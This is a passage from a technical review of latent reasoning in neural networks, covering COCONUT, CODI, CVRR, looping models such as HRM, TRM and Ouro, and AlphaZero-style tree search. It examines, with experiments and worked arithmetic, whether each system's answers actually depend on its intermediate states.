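Responsiveness fell by 31 points in the single training round when a third latent state replaced a third written step. To test whether longer training explained the drop, Jin and colleagues kept the model at two latent states for six extra rounds. Responsiveness stayed between 0.64 and 0.69, then fell to 0.44 as soon as they added the third.

The most successful change Jin and colleagues made was to give each latent state a target. If a written step had concluded that Alex is a rorpus, they trained the latent state that replaced it to predict the first token of "rorpus". In runs that used this method from the first latent stage, final responsiveness was 0.30, compared with 0.10 under standard training, and accuracy rose from 90% to 96%. But the model still followed edits much less often than one that wrote out its reasoning. The researchers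 tested these runs on edited questions, so the improvement doesn't establish that the answers came to depend more on the latent states.

They also mixed in examples from earlier stages, which kept some steps in writing. This made no difference when the model reasoned entirely in latent states. When it used two latent states and wrote the remaining steps, responsiveness rose from 0.10 to 0.53, but accuracy fell from 90% to 84%. The model could still follow the changed facts, but did so only when it wrote some of its reasoning.

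### Latent states matter more in arithmetic

Removing the latent states gives very different results on the two tasks. Aswal and colleagues trained separate GPT-2 models for each and then skipped the latent steps at test time:

| System | Graph puzzles | States removed | Grade-school maths | States removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCONUT | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| COCONUT, mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
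| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

COCONUT needs its latent states for arithmetic but not for the graph puzzles. Removing them lowers its arithmetic accuracy to 7.7%, but that drop overstates how much their content contributes. Hao and colleagues' answer-only GPT-2 model scored 16.5%, so removal probably also disrupts a model trained to produce latent states before answering.

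Removing the latent states made the mixed-stage model better at arithmetic, probably because it had still been trained on examples with written steps and could write out its reasoning instead. Without latent states it scored 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a model trained only on written reasoning.

A patching test gives better evidence that latent states affect arithmetic answers. Aswal and colleagues took a model's latent states from one question, inserted them when the model was given a different question, and measured how far the output moved back toward its output for the first question. In arithmetic, inserting all the latent states restored that output more than inserting any other part they tested, for both COCONUT and CODI. On graph puzzles, it restored almost nothing. The arithmetic result is an indirect effect, because the latent states changed the answer while the model was reading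 a different question.

Aswal and colleagues argue that influence is a matter of degree, and that a model may be able to use latent states it doesn't need. On the graph puzzles, they found the directions within COCONUT's latent states that most affected the training loss. Amplifying the states up to a hundredfold along these directions changed more answers than amplifying them along random directions. This shows that the latent states can affect the answer, but such large changes are a poor guide to their normal influence.

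In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach the more favourable conclusion that latent steps are "causally functional". They set one latent state at a time to zero in COCONUT and CODI models built on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. This changed 10–20% or more of the answers to grade-school maths problems in several cases, but mostly less than 10% of the answers to commonsense questions. Some states mattered much more than others, and early states often affected late ones directly, whereas written steps mainly affected the next step.

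This conclusion is compatible with the graph results, because the two come from different tasks. Replacing the states with zeros may also have increased the effect, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the network normally produces and can disrupt the answer whether or not the model needed the original state. When Jin and colleagues replaced the latent states of a Llama CODI model on graph puzzles, zeros changed 36.9% of answers, while average states changed 0.4% and noise changed 1.4%.

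*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) draws more optimistic conclusions than its measurements justify. It describes latent states as faithful, compressed versions of written reasoning steps, and shows that a simple linear formula can predict the internal states behind those steps from the latent states. But removing every latent state changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting a whole latent sequence from one problem to another changed 2.5%, compared with 95.0% for transplanted written reasoning. Small edits designed to favour a particular answer changed up to 24.1%, so latent states can influence the model's answers, but the transplants suggest that the model normally gets most of what it needs from elsewhere.

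The format of the answer may matter too. Jin and colleagues trained separate COCONUT models on two versions of the same maths problems, one with two options and one that required a number. They replaced all the latent states with noise at the start and end of latent training:

| Answer format | Answers changed at the start | Answers changed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | 31.6% | 10.1% |
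| Any number | 64.1% | 87.4% |

An open-ended answer can change in more ways, which may explain why its rates are higher throughout, but not why the trends run in opposite directions. The models also went from two latent states to six, so the noise replaced more of them at the end. This could have contributed to the rise for open-ended answers and makes the fall for two options more striking. COCONUT was more accurate than written reasoning with two options (86.8% against 82.8%) but less accurate with open-ended answers (35.6% against 44.6%). Its advantage appeared in the format where its answers depended less on the latent states. Jin and colleagues caution that the models learned from different formats and wrong options, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of format.

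### Closing the other routes from an image

A designer can force the answer to depend on a latent state by removing the model's other sources of information, much as an attention mask does for written reasoning. Park, Jung and Kang (2026), in *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary*, do this for models that answer questions about images. They first replaced the latent states of existing latent visual reasoners and found that accuracy stayed nearly the same for several of them. For one, UniVLR, it changed by at most half a percentage point. These models could still get information from the image through other stored states.

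Their alternative, Causal Visual Recurrent Reasoning (CVRR), adapts Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both text and images. It works as follows:

1. The model processes the image and the question together through its first 21 layers. By then, the states at the question's words contain information from the image. These become the first latent state, h₁, and the system keeps the states at the image positions as v.
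2. The system runs layer 21 again with a small trained adapter, F. Each pass updates the latent state while reading the same image states, by the rule hₜ = ½hₜ₋₁ + ½F(hₜ₋₁, v).
3. After three updates, the system deletes v and every cached state that contains information from the image.
4. The upper layers answer from h₄. The lower layers use cached states from a separate run on the question alone, so they have no access to the image.

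If I is the image, this design guarantees that

p(A | I, Q, h₄) = p(A | Q, h₄)

The separation applies only to the image. The answerer still receives the text of the question, and can use any clues in its wording.

On V*, a set of 191 questions about high-resolution images, CVRR scored 81.2%, slightly above the original model's 79.6%. Park and colleagues retrained six earlier latent visual reasoners with the same restriction, and they scored only 35.6% to 39.8%. A version of CVRR with no visual information scored 37.2%, so the earlier systems passed almost nothing useful about the image through their latent states. On another image benchmark, MME-RealWorld-Lite, CVRR scored 4.1 points below the original model. Ordinary training on the same data lowered the score by 6.1 points, so the restriction doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop.

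### What re-reading the image adds

Park and colleagues retrained versions of CVRR without some of its parts. They also tested it on MMVP, which has pairs of similar-looking images and gives credit only when the model answers both questions in a pair correctly:

| Version | V* | MMVP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full CVRR | 81.2% | 52.7% |
| No updates: answer from h₁ | 75.4% | 22.7% |
| Updates without re-reading the image | 69.1% | 18.0% |
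| Re-reading without the learned update | 76.4% | 32.7% |
| First latent state formed without the image | 37.2% | 2.0% |

Removing the re-reading lowered scores by 12.0 points on V* and 34.7 on MMVP pairs. Answering directly from h₁ gave better results than updating it without the image, so some of that loss came from the remaining updates making the state worse. Compared with h₁ alone, the full system scored 5.8 points higher on V*, or 11 questions, and 30 points higher on MMVP pairs. Re-reading therefore matters far more for telling similar images apart than for V*, where most of the ability was already present in h₁.

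The answers also follow the visual content of the latent state. On V*, replacing the final state with one from a matched example with a different answer cut accuracy from 81.2% to 14.0%. This swap also changed what the state contained about the question, so Park and colleagues repeated the test on pairs of MMVP images that shared a question. Using the state from the other image cut accuracy from 73.3% to 26.7%, below the 50.0% for a state with no image information. The other image's state pushed the model toward wrong answers, which is good evidence that the answer depends on what the state contains.

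### A latent state can be necessary and still unreadable

CVRR makes the answer depend on the latent state for visual information, but a person can't read h₄ as they could read "the customer paid 50, so subtract 42 from 50". Park and colleagues can identify which regions of an image affect the answer at each update, but not what the model inferred from them. The score of 75.4% on V* suggests that the answer may also be largely settled in h₁, before any updates.

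Latent states also have far more room than words to carry an answer settled in advance. A hidden state in the smallest GPT-2 model contains 768 numbers. At 32 bits per number, the precision Jin and colleagues used for COCONUT, one state has a nominal capacity of

768 × 32 = 24,576 bits

compared with about 17 bits for a single Llama 3 token. The network can't use all of this space reliably, but a short answer needs very little of it.

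Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, point out that readers can see when written reasoning omits a condition of the problem, but not when a latent state does. Their method, ReLAT, temporarily adjusts the model before each answer so that it can better reconstruct the question from its latent states. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems was 73.3% with ReLAT, compared with 56.7% with an earlier latent method.

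Reconstruction tests whether the latent states preserve the question, not whether they contain sound reasoning. In the ticket problem, they could record the three tickets, the price of 14 and the payment of 50 without containing any step towards the answer, 8. ReLAT then generates its answer from the original question, so even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show that the answer came from the latent states.

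## What do looping networks that refine an answer show?

CVRR updates its latent state three times before it answers. Looping networks do all of their reasoning through such updates. They run the same layers many times, produce a complete draft answer on each pass and output the last draft. The answer always comes from the final latent state, but it may not depend on earlier states.

### A slow module and a fast one

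Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network of this kind for puzzles on grids. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and two modules, each a small transformer with its own latent state. The fast module updates its state z_L several times, and then the slow module updates its state z_H once:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

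Here x is the puzzle, and the system reads its answer from z_H. One pass has four fast updates and two slow ones, and an outer loop carries both states into the next pass, up to 16 times. Wang and colleagues intend the slow module to plan and the fast one to handle detailed computation. After training on about 1,000 examples, HRM solved 55.0% of a set of very hard sudokus and 74.5% of a set of large mazes. A transformer of the same size that answered in one pass solved none of the puzzles in either set.

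Since the answer comes from z_H alone, the design guarantees that

p(A | x, z_H) = p(A | z_H)

This formula shows very little, because every neural network's output depends on its last layer in the same way, even if the network answers at once with no reasoning. Whether the answer depends on the states from earlier passes matters more, and two features of HRM make that uncertain.

The puzzle enters every fast update, so a late pass could solve it again from the beginning. The training method, called deep supervision, also doesn't directly teach a pass to leave information that would help a later one. After each pass, the training program compares the draft with the correct answer and adjusts the network, but the learning signal doesn't travel back into earlier passes. Each pass therefore learns to produce the answer from whatever state it receives.

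### Which parts produced the scores

HRM also scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which the solver sees two or three examples of a rule for transforming coloured grids and must apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, examined the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of that work.

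ARC Prize then removed components to see which ones mattered. The outer loop, with its training signal at every pass, raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while replacing an ordinary transformer with the slow and fast modules raised it only from 35.7% to 39.0% (figures quoted in *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025).

Later work on sudoku supports this result. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained looping transformers with one latent state instead of two. The best version of one of these transformers solved 51.4% of 500 puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while transformers that made a single pass solved at most 0.4%. The looping transformers' scores varied greatly during training, so their small lead over HRM means little, but their lead over the single-pass transformers is very large. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) also tested variants of the design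 in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, and Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, cite those results as evidence that the two-module structure contributes little.

Repeated refinement therefore accounts for most of HRM's accuracy, and the division between a planner and a worker for little of it.

### Keeping the reasoning apart from the answer

Jolicoeur-Martineau's own design, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), drops the idea of a planner and gives the two states plainer roles. One state, y, is the current answer in the network's internal format. The other, z, is latent reasoning that doesn't correspond to an answer. A single two-layer network updates both:

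z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

The system does this three times in each pass and makes up to 16 passes. The question x is included only when the network updates z, and whether x is present determines which of its two tasks the network performs.

When TRM updates y, it resembles a language model with an attention mask between question and answer, and it has the same loophole. The six preceding updates to z all used the question as input, so z could already contain the finished answer, and the update to y could simply copy it.

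Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the split on the same hard sudokus:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| y and z, one shared network | 87.4% |
| y and z, a separate network for each | 82.4% |
| y and six separate reasoning states | 77.6% |
| One state for both reasoning and answer | 71.9% |

Keeping reasoning and answer in separate states raised the score by 15.5 points. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that a single state has less room for the reasoning because it must also store the draft answer. The single-state version also differs in feeding the question into every update, including the last one before the answer, which may have contributed to the gap. Using separate parameters for reasoning and answering made the system worse, probably because a larger network overfits such a small training set.

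The table reports only accuracy. To test whether y depends on z, someone would have to change z early enough that later updates could undo the change.

On ARC-AGI-1, the version of TRM with attention scored 44.6%. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model reached most of its final accuracy at the first recursion step, so later updates added little. Voting over 1,000 samples added 10.75 points. The model also receives a learned label that identifies each task, and replacing this label with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. The training data included the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, each with its label. Much of TRM's information about a task's rule therefore seems to come from training, through the label, rather than from reasoning about the input grid.

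### When later passes erase earlier ones

A one-line rule shows how a loop can produce an answer that doesn't depend on any particular state along the way:

x ← x/2 + 3

Starting from 0, x becomes 3, then 4.5, then 5.25. Starting from 100, it becomes 53, then 29.5, then 17.75. Both sequences approach 6, and so does every other, because each step halves the distance to 6:

(x/2 + 3) − 6 = (x − 6)/2

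Mathematicians call a rule like this a contraction, and 6 is its fixed point, the value it leaves unchanged. Adding 100 to x with ten steps to go changes the result by 100/2¹⁰, or about 0.1. Adding it with one step to go changes the result by 50. Two experimenters would therefore disagree about whether the answer depends on the states if one edited only early states and the other edited only the last.

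Now let the 3 stand for the question, and call it q. The rule x ← x/2 + q has the fixed point 2q. If q changes from 3 to 5 halfway through a long run, x ends up near 10 regardless of its value when q changed. The question has a large direct effect on the answer and almost no indirect effect through the early states. The loop is still necessary, since without it x would stay at its starting value. But an error in an early state would give a reader no reason to doubt the answer.

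This is possible only because the rule takes q as an input at every step. If the question only set the starting value of x, a contraction would give the same answer to every question. To be useful, a loop that uses the question only at the start must either stop before it converges or have several fixed points, where the starting value determines which one it reaches. In both cases, the early states affect the answer.

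Wang and colleagues train HRM with a shortcut that sends the learning signal through only the last update of each module. They justify the shortcut by assuming that HRM settles at a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that they apply it after a handful of updates, while HRM's states are still changing. TRM solved 87.4% of the sudokus when trained through a full round of updates, but 56.5% when trained with the shortcut. Forcing the network to converge to a fixed point made it less accurate.

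### Does HRM reason or guess?

Ren and Liu tested the fixed-point assumption by giving HRM sudokus with only one row or one cell left to fill. The model often found the solution within the first few passes and then changed it to a wrong one. Its answer stayed stable on only about 75% of these puzzles, and it sometimes failed on every pass at a puzzle with a single blank. It had been trained only on very hard puzzles, so during training it had seldom had to keep a nearly finished grid unchanged. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles eliminated these failures and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

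On a single hard puzzle, HRM's error drops quickly at first, stays level for many passes, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches zero. Because the sudden drops happen at different times on different puzzles, the average error falls smoothly from pass to pass, which looks like gradual reasoning. Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as refining its solution step by step, but their accuracy curves are averages too, so they don't contradict Ren and Liu on this point.

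Ren and Liu also found that some puzzles have at least two fixed points, one correct and one false. When they started the network's state closer to the correct one, it reached the solution in one or two passes, but when they started it closer to the false one, it stayed there for many passes or permanently. At the false fixed point they examined, the draft grid contained few repeated digits, and moving towards the correct solution first increased the number of repeats. They suggest that the network behaves as if it were minimising repeats and had become stuck, but they do not claim that it runs this procedure.

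They conclude that HRM guesses instead of reasoning, since it accepts the first fixed point it reaches. As evidence, they note that extra attempts greatly improve its accuracy. They swapped the digits in each puzzle to make equivalent puzzles, ran ten copies of the network saved at different stages of training, and took a majority vote among the runs that finished. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy to 96.9%.

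Extra attempts help, but this is weak evidence that the network is guessing, because a systematic search that gets stuck also benefits from a fresh start. The false fixed points are more informative because they show that, on some puzzles, the state at an early pass determines the answer even though the network rereads the puzzle on every later pass. The network will erase a small edit that leaves its state near the same fixed point, but an edit that moves the state across the boundary between fixed points can change the whole grid.

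### Replacing the states of a running model

In one experiment, Rodrigues and Kang set HRM's slow state to zero, and in another they replaced it with the slow state from a different sudoku. The network still read the original puzzle at each pass. Without intervention, HRM filled 81.8% of cells correctly in the first experiment and 78.3% in the second.

| Change to the slow state | Change in correct cells |
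|---|---|
| Zeros at the first pass | −6.8 points |
| Zeros at the last pass | −26.0 points |
| Zeros at every pass | −19.3 points |
| Another puzzle's state at the fifth pass | −60.6 points |
| Another puzzle's state at the last pass | −66.7 points |

When HRM's memory was set to zeros at the first pass, the network recovered most of its accuracy, as one would expect if later passes can start again from the puzzle. Setting the memory to zeros at every pass left 62.5% of cells correct, about the same as the best transformer that made only one pass (61.9%), so HRM gained almost nothing from looping without its memory. Accuracy fell further when the memory was set to zeros at the last pass alone, which suggests that part of that drop probably comes from an abrupt mismatch between the two states rather than from lost information.

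The swaps are much better evidence that the answer depends on earlier states. After the swap at the fifth pass, HRM had eleven more passes with access to the correct puzzle, but it mostly failed to correct its state. Only 17.7% of cells ended up right, and two unrelated sudoku solutions would agree on about 11%. The outputs also moved towards the other puzzle's solution and overwrote some of the digits printed in the correct puzzle.

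Ren and Liu's idea about conflicts may explain why swapping in the state from another puzzle does so much more harm than replacing the state with zeros. Their measure of conflict counts repeated digits in rows, columns and boxes, but not mismatches with the printed clues. A largely finished solution to another puzzle has few repeats, so the network could get stuck on it, whereas a state of zeros contains no solution to get stuck on.

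The result was different for mazes, where swapping the slow state at the fifth pass reduced the share of valid paths by 0.8 points and swapping the fast state reduced it by 43.2. The network evidently rebuilt the slow state from the fast one. HRM reads its answer from the slow state in both tasks, but the information that lasts from pass to pass is in the slow state for sudokus and in the fast state for mazes. A designer therefore can't tell from the architecture which state constrains the answer. Mazes also need little looping, since the share of valid paths rose from 24.7% to 88.7% after one further pass and then levelled off near 93%.

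The answer depends on these states in ways that people can't read. Rodrigues and Kang trained simple probes that detected from HRM's states whether a sudoku cell broke a rule, with about 88% accuracy. But removing the direction a probe had found hurt HRM's performance no more than removing a random one. As with CODI, being able to read information in a state doesn't show that the network uses it.

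### Language models that loop

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to general text. Its Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and send every token through the same stack of layers four times before predicting the next one. A learned gate can stop the loop early when a token seems easy. On most reported benchmarks, the two models match ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

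Looping makes Ouro more accurate. On MMLU's exam questions, the smaller model scored 41.2% after one loop, 60.4% after two and 67.5% after four. Zhu and colleagues also trained small models on invented biographies and found that looping didn't increase the number of facts they could store. Looping did improve performance on tasks that require combining facts or arithmetic steps.

Geiping and colleagues (2025) built an earlier recurrent-depth model in the same line of work as Ouro. It starts each token's loop from a random state and feeds the embedded text back in on every pass. Training it to predict well from random starting states encourages it to reach the same answer from any of them, just as repeatedly applying x/2 + 3 approaches 6 from any starting number. If the training fully achieves this, the starting state has no influence on the answer, and an early state has little.

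Ouro embeds the text only once, at the start, but later loops can still use information from the question. Each word of the question keeps its own latent state from loop to loop, and in every loop the position that produces the answer can attend to those states.

### Ouro's claim to faithful reasoning

Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's latent reasoning is more faithful than written reasoning. They define a faithful process as one that is correct and causally tied to the answer, so altering an intermediate state should alter the answer. They observe whether the model's answer changes from one loop to the next rather than altering intermediate states because, they write, "we cannot manipulate the latent reasoning process".

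Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora, many of them ambiguous, and asked whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. The answers after the second and third loops agreed on 551 pairs, and those after the second and fourth on 361. From the fourth loop on, successive answers agreed almost every time. Probes trained on the state at the end of one loop also couldn't reliably predict the next loop's answer. By contrast, a probe could predict the final answer of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning, almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.99). Zhu and colleagues conclude that Ouro keeps updating its decision, whereas Qwen's reasoning barely affects an answer it has already settled on.

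These results are good evidence that Ouro's answer isn't fixed after the second loop, but poor evidence that its later answers depend on earlier reasoning. A network that ignored its previous state and solved the problem in a new way on each loop could disagree with itself constantly, and that low agreement would make it seem faithful. If a network instead copied its previous answer every time, it would always agree with itself and seem unfaithful, even though its output depended entirely on the previous state.

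The figure of 361 is itself odd. There are only two possible answers, so two sets of random, evenly split guesses would agree on about 500 pairs. Agreement well below that suggests that the model's overall preference shifted between loops. If it answered "yes" to 80% of pairs after the second loop and to 27% after the fourth, with no connection between the two sets of answers, they would agree on

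0.80 × 0.27 + 0.20 × 0.73 ≈ 0.36

of the pairs. A general shift from "yes" to "no" could therefore produce the reported disagreement without any reasoning about individual pairs.

Zhu and colleagues offer two explanations for the near-perfect agreement after the fourth loop: the model never trained with more than four loops, and its answers may be approaching a fixed point. But Ouro can't be approaching a fixed point on every task. On olympiad problems in maths and science, the larger reasoning model scored 76.4% with four loops and 39.3% with eight, so its computation was still changing after the fourth. The model wrote out its reasoning in those tests, so small changes to each token may have built up over a long text.

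They also argue that the sequence of latent states must be the causal path to the answer, since the model computes nothing outside it. The same is true of the layers in any network, including one that settles on its answer immediately. Decoding a state after each loop gives a draft answer, such as "yes", without the reasons for it.

Zhu and colleagues have released the Ouro models, so other researchers can alter the models' states. A useful test would replace only the state at the position that produces the answer, after the second loop, and keep the states of the question's words. If the fourth loop still gave the original answer, the later loops would have recomputed it from the question. Swapping the whole state, as Rodrigues and Kang did with HRM's slow state, would prove nothing here, because Ouro's state contains all the model's information about the question and replacing it would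 amount to asking a different question.

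## Does choosing an answer by search tie it to the search?

A looping network produces its own final answer, whereas in tree search a separate program chooses it. A neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions. The program uses this output to explore possible continuations, then picks a move from the results by a fixed rule. The best-known examples are DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and AlphaZero, which also plays chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

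### How the program picks a move

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a network with two outputs for every position. One is a set of priors, the probabilities the network gives to the possible moves before any search. The other is a value, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

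The program builds a tree in which each branch is a move. It does this by running many simulations, each with three steps:

1. **Select:** Starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each point until it reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree.
2. **Expand and evaluate:** The network supplies a value for the new position and priors for the moves available there.
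3. **Back up:** The program adds one to the visit count of every move along the path and updates each move's average value.

The score that guides selection is

score = V + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where V is the move's average value so far, P is its prior, n is the number of visits to this move, and N is the number of visits to all moves from the same position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. A move with a high prior and few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the visits add up, so the values gradually take over from the priors.

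When the simulations end, the program plays the move with the most visits. (Early in its training games, it instead picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, for variety.) If Q is the position, C the list of visit counts and A the move, the design guarantees that

p(A | Q, C) = p(A | C)

The last step is also a case of entailment, because the move follows from the visit counts by a rule that anyone can check. But a similar guarantee meant little for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, because its final state could hold an answer that the network had found immediately. Visit counts can be just as uninformative if the priors send every simulation to the same move.

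### A search over two moves

Suppose a player can either capture a piece or retreat. The network gives capturing a prior of 0.8 and retreating a prior of 0.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every visit to a move return the same value, 0.3 for capturing and 0.6 for retreating, and let a move without visits count as 0. The constant c is 1, and the square root is of N + 1 instead of N, so that the priors decide the first simulation. (Under the published rule, both moves would start with a score of zero.)

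Before the ninth simulation, capturing has eight visits and retreating has none, so the square root is √9 = 3. The scores are

capture: 0.3 + 0.8 × 3 / 9 = 0.567

retreat: 0 + 0.2 × 3 / 1 = 0.600

and the program tries retreating for the first time. The table shows some of the simulations around this point:

| Simulation | Score for capturing | Score for retreating | Visits afterwards (capture, retreat) |
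|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1, 0 |
| 8 | 0.583 | 0.566 | 8, 0 |
| 9 | 0.567 | 0.600 | 8, 1 |
| 10 | 0.581 | 0.916 | 8, 2 |
| 17 | 0.666 | 0.692 | 8, 9 |
| 19 | 0.687 | 0.679 | 9, 10 |
| 20 | 0.658 | 0.681 | 9, 11 |

A program that stopped after eight simulations would choose the capture, which the network's priors favored. After twenty it would choose the retreat, which would have 11 visits to the capture's 9. After a hundred the retreat would lead by 76 visits to 24.

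Changing the values shows the same difference. If retreating were worth only 0.3, a search of twenty simulations would switch to capturing, by 16 visits to 4. A search of eight simulations would capture in either case, because none of its simulations reaches the position after a retreat. Its tree resembles post hoc reasoning, since the network had determined the move before the search began.

The example also shows that the chosen move can lag behind the values in the tree. From the ninth simulation, the tree shows that retreating is worth twice as much as capturing, but retreating doesn't lead in visits until the seventeenth. A program that stopped after twelve simulations would therefore capture, even though capturing has the lower value in its tree.

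*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) lists this delay among the reasons why AlphaZero's method does badly with few simulations. The paper shows that the visit counts approximate a compromise between the values and the priors. If y is a set of probabilities for the moves, the best compromise is the y that maximises

Σ y × V − λ × KL(P, y)

The first term is the average value of a move drawn from y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far y has moved from the priors P. The weight λ is

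λ = c × √N / (m + N)

for m possible moves. In the example, λ is 0.28 after 8 simulations, 0.20 after 20 and 0.01 after 10,000, so the priors matter less as the search grows. The paper proposes using the exact compromise in place of the visit counts. In the two-move example, that would favour retreating after 12 simulations instead of 17.

### How much search changes the result

AlphaGo Zero played much better with search than without it. Silver and colleagues measured playing strength in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Without search, when it played whichever move its network gave the highest prior probability, its rating was 3,055. With a gap that large, the version with search would win practically every game.

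Even so, the network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. One reason is that the network learned from search. During training, the program adjusted the priors to match the visit counts from earlier searches, so a prior of 0.8 can reflect the results of many searches of similar positions.

Chess programs gain less from search, though still a good deal. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. They tested each with its priors only, with its value network only and with a search of 400 simulations:

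| Program | Priors only | Values only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Their own entry was a transformer with 270 million parameters that estimates how good each legal move is and plays the one it rates highest, without looking ahead. It was rated 2,299 in the tournament and 2,895 in fast online games against people, where the latter is grandmaster level. The two scales aren't comparable. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search (95.6%).

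This transformer also depends partly on search. It learned from 15.3 billion evaluations by Stockfish, a chess engine that searches. Ruoss and colleagues also let Stockfish choose among the transformer's top moves when all of them seemed certain to win, because the transformer otherwise tended to play aimlessly in won positions. It was still rated well below Stockfish, which reached 2,935 with 1.5 seconds per move. The strongest engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero.

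A better network can also make up for a smaller search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero defeated a then-current version of Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero relied more on its network's judgement of each position and less on the number of positions it searched.

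Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, applied the method to a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters that had trained only on game records and engine evaluations written as text. In what they call external search, a separate program runs the simulations and plays the most visited move. These are their estimated chess ratings:

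| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

A hundred simulations added only 65 points, and 2,000 added 286. The gain was larger in Connect Four, where every version with search was at least 244 points stronger than the model alone.

These ratings are good evidence that search changes some moves for the better, but they don't measure how often. A program whose search picked the network's first choice on 95 moves out of 100 could still win many more games than the network alone because of the other five. To find out how often the move depended on the search, a researcher would have to compare the network's first choice with the final move in each position.

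### Searching over written reasoning

In 2023, Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts, a method that applies tree search to written reasoning. Each branch is a possible next step in the reasoning. A program asks a language model for several next steps, scores them and continues from the most promising ones.

Later work shows that such a search is only as good as its scores. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step and discards the rest. With a beam width of 4, the program extends each of four partial solutions in four ways and keeps the best four of the sixteen results. They ran it with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in maths, science, medicine and logic, scoring steps either by the model's own confidence in the text or with a separately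 trained scorer. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with writing a single solution:

| Model | Scored by the model's confidence | Scored by a trained scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The models and the search procedure were the same in both columns, so the choice among solutions clearly depended on the scores.

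Dalal and colleagues explain the losses by luck. If scores contain random error of typical size σ, the best-scoring of n − 1 wrong steps gets an undeserved bonus of about

σ × √(2 ln(n − 1))

which is 2.3σ when there are sixteen candidates. They conclude that a wide enough search will do worse than no search. This doesn't follow from their assumptions. They assume that the correct step scores higher than the wrong ones on average, and in that case choosing the top score always beats choosing a candidate at random, however many there are. Luck can make a search nearly useless, but for a search to do harm, the scores have to favour wrong steps. The loss for Llama is also only about one and a half times its standard error, so it may not be real.

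*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that once a search has discarded every partial solution leading to a correct answer, no later computation can recover that answer. Under AlphaZero's rule, the search can still return to a neglected move, because that move's bonus keeps growing as the search visits the other moves.

How a search spends its computation also affects how well it performs. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) describes a search that chooses where to branch based partly on how many tokens remain in its budget. With budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens, it consistently did better than searches that didn't take the budget into account.

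*Can I Have Your Order?* (2026) uses tree search to choose the order in which a diffusion language model writes the parts of an answer. This type of model can fill in parts of a text in any order. The search raised average accuracy on six sets of maths, science and programming problems from 68.0% to 74.5%. With the same amount of computation, two simpler methods lowered accuracy, beam search to 63.8% and picking the best of several complete answers to 61.8%. The improvement therefore came from the tree search and not just from extra computation. But this tree contains choices about which part to write next, so a reader would learn little from even a complete record of it about why an answer is correct.

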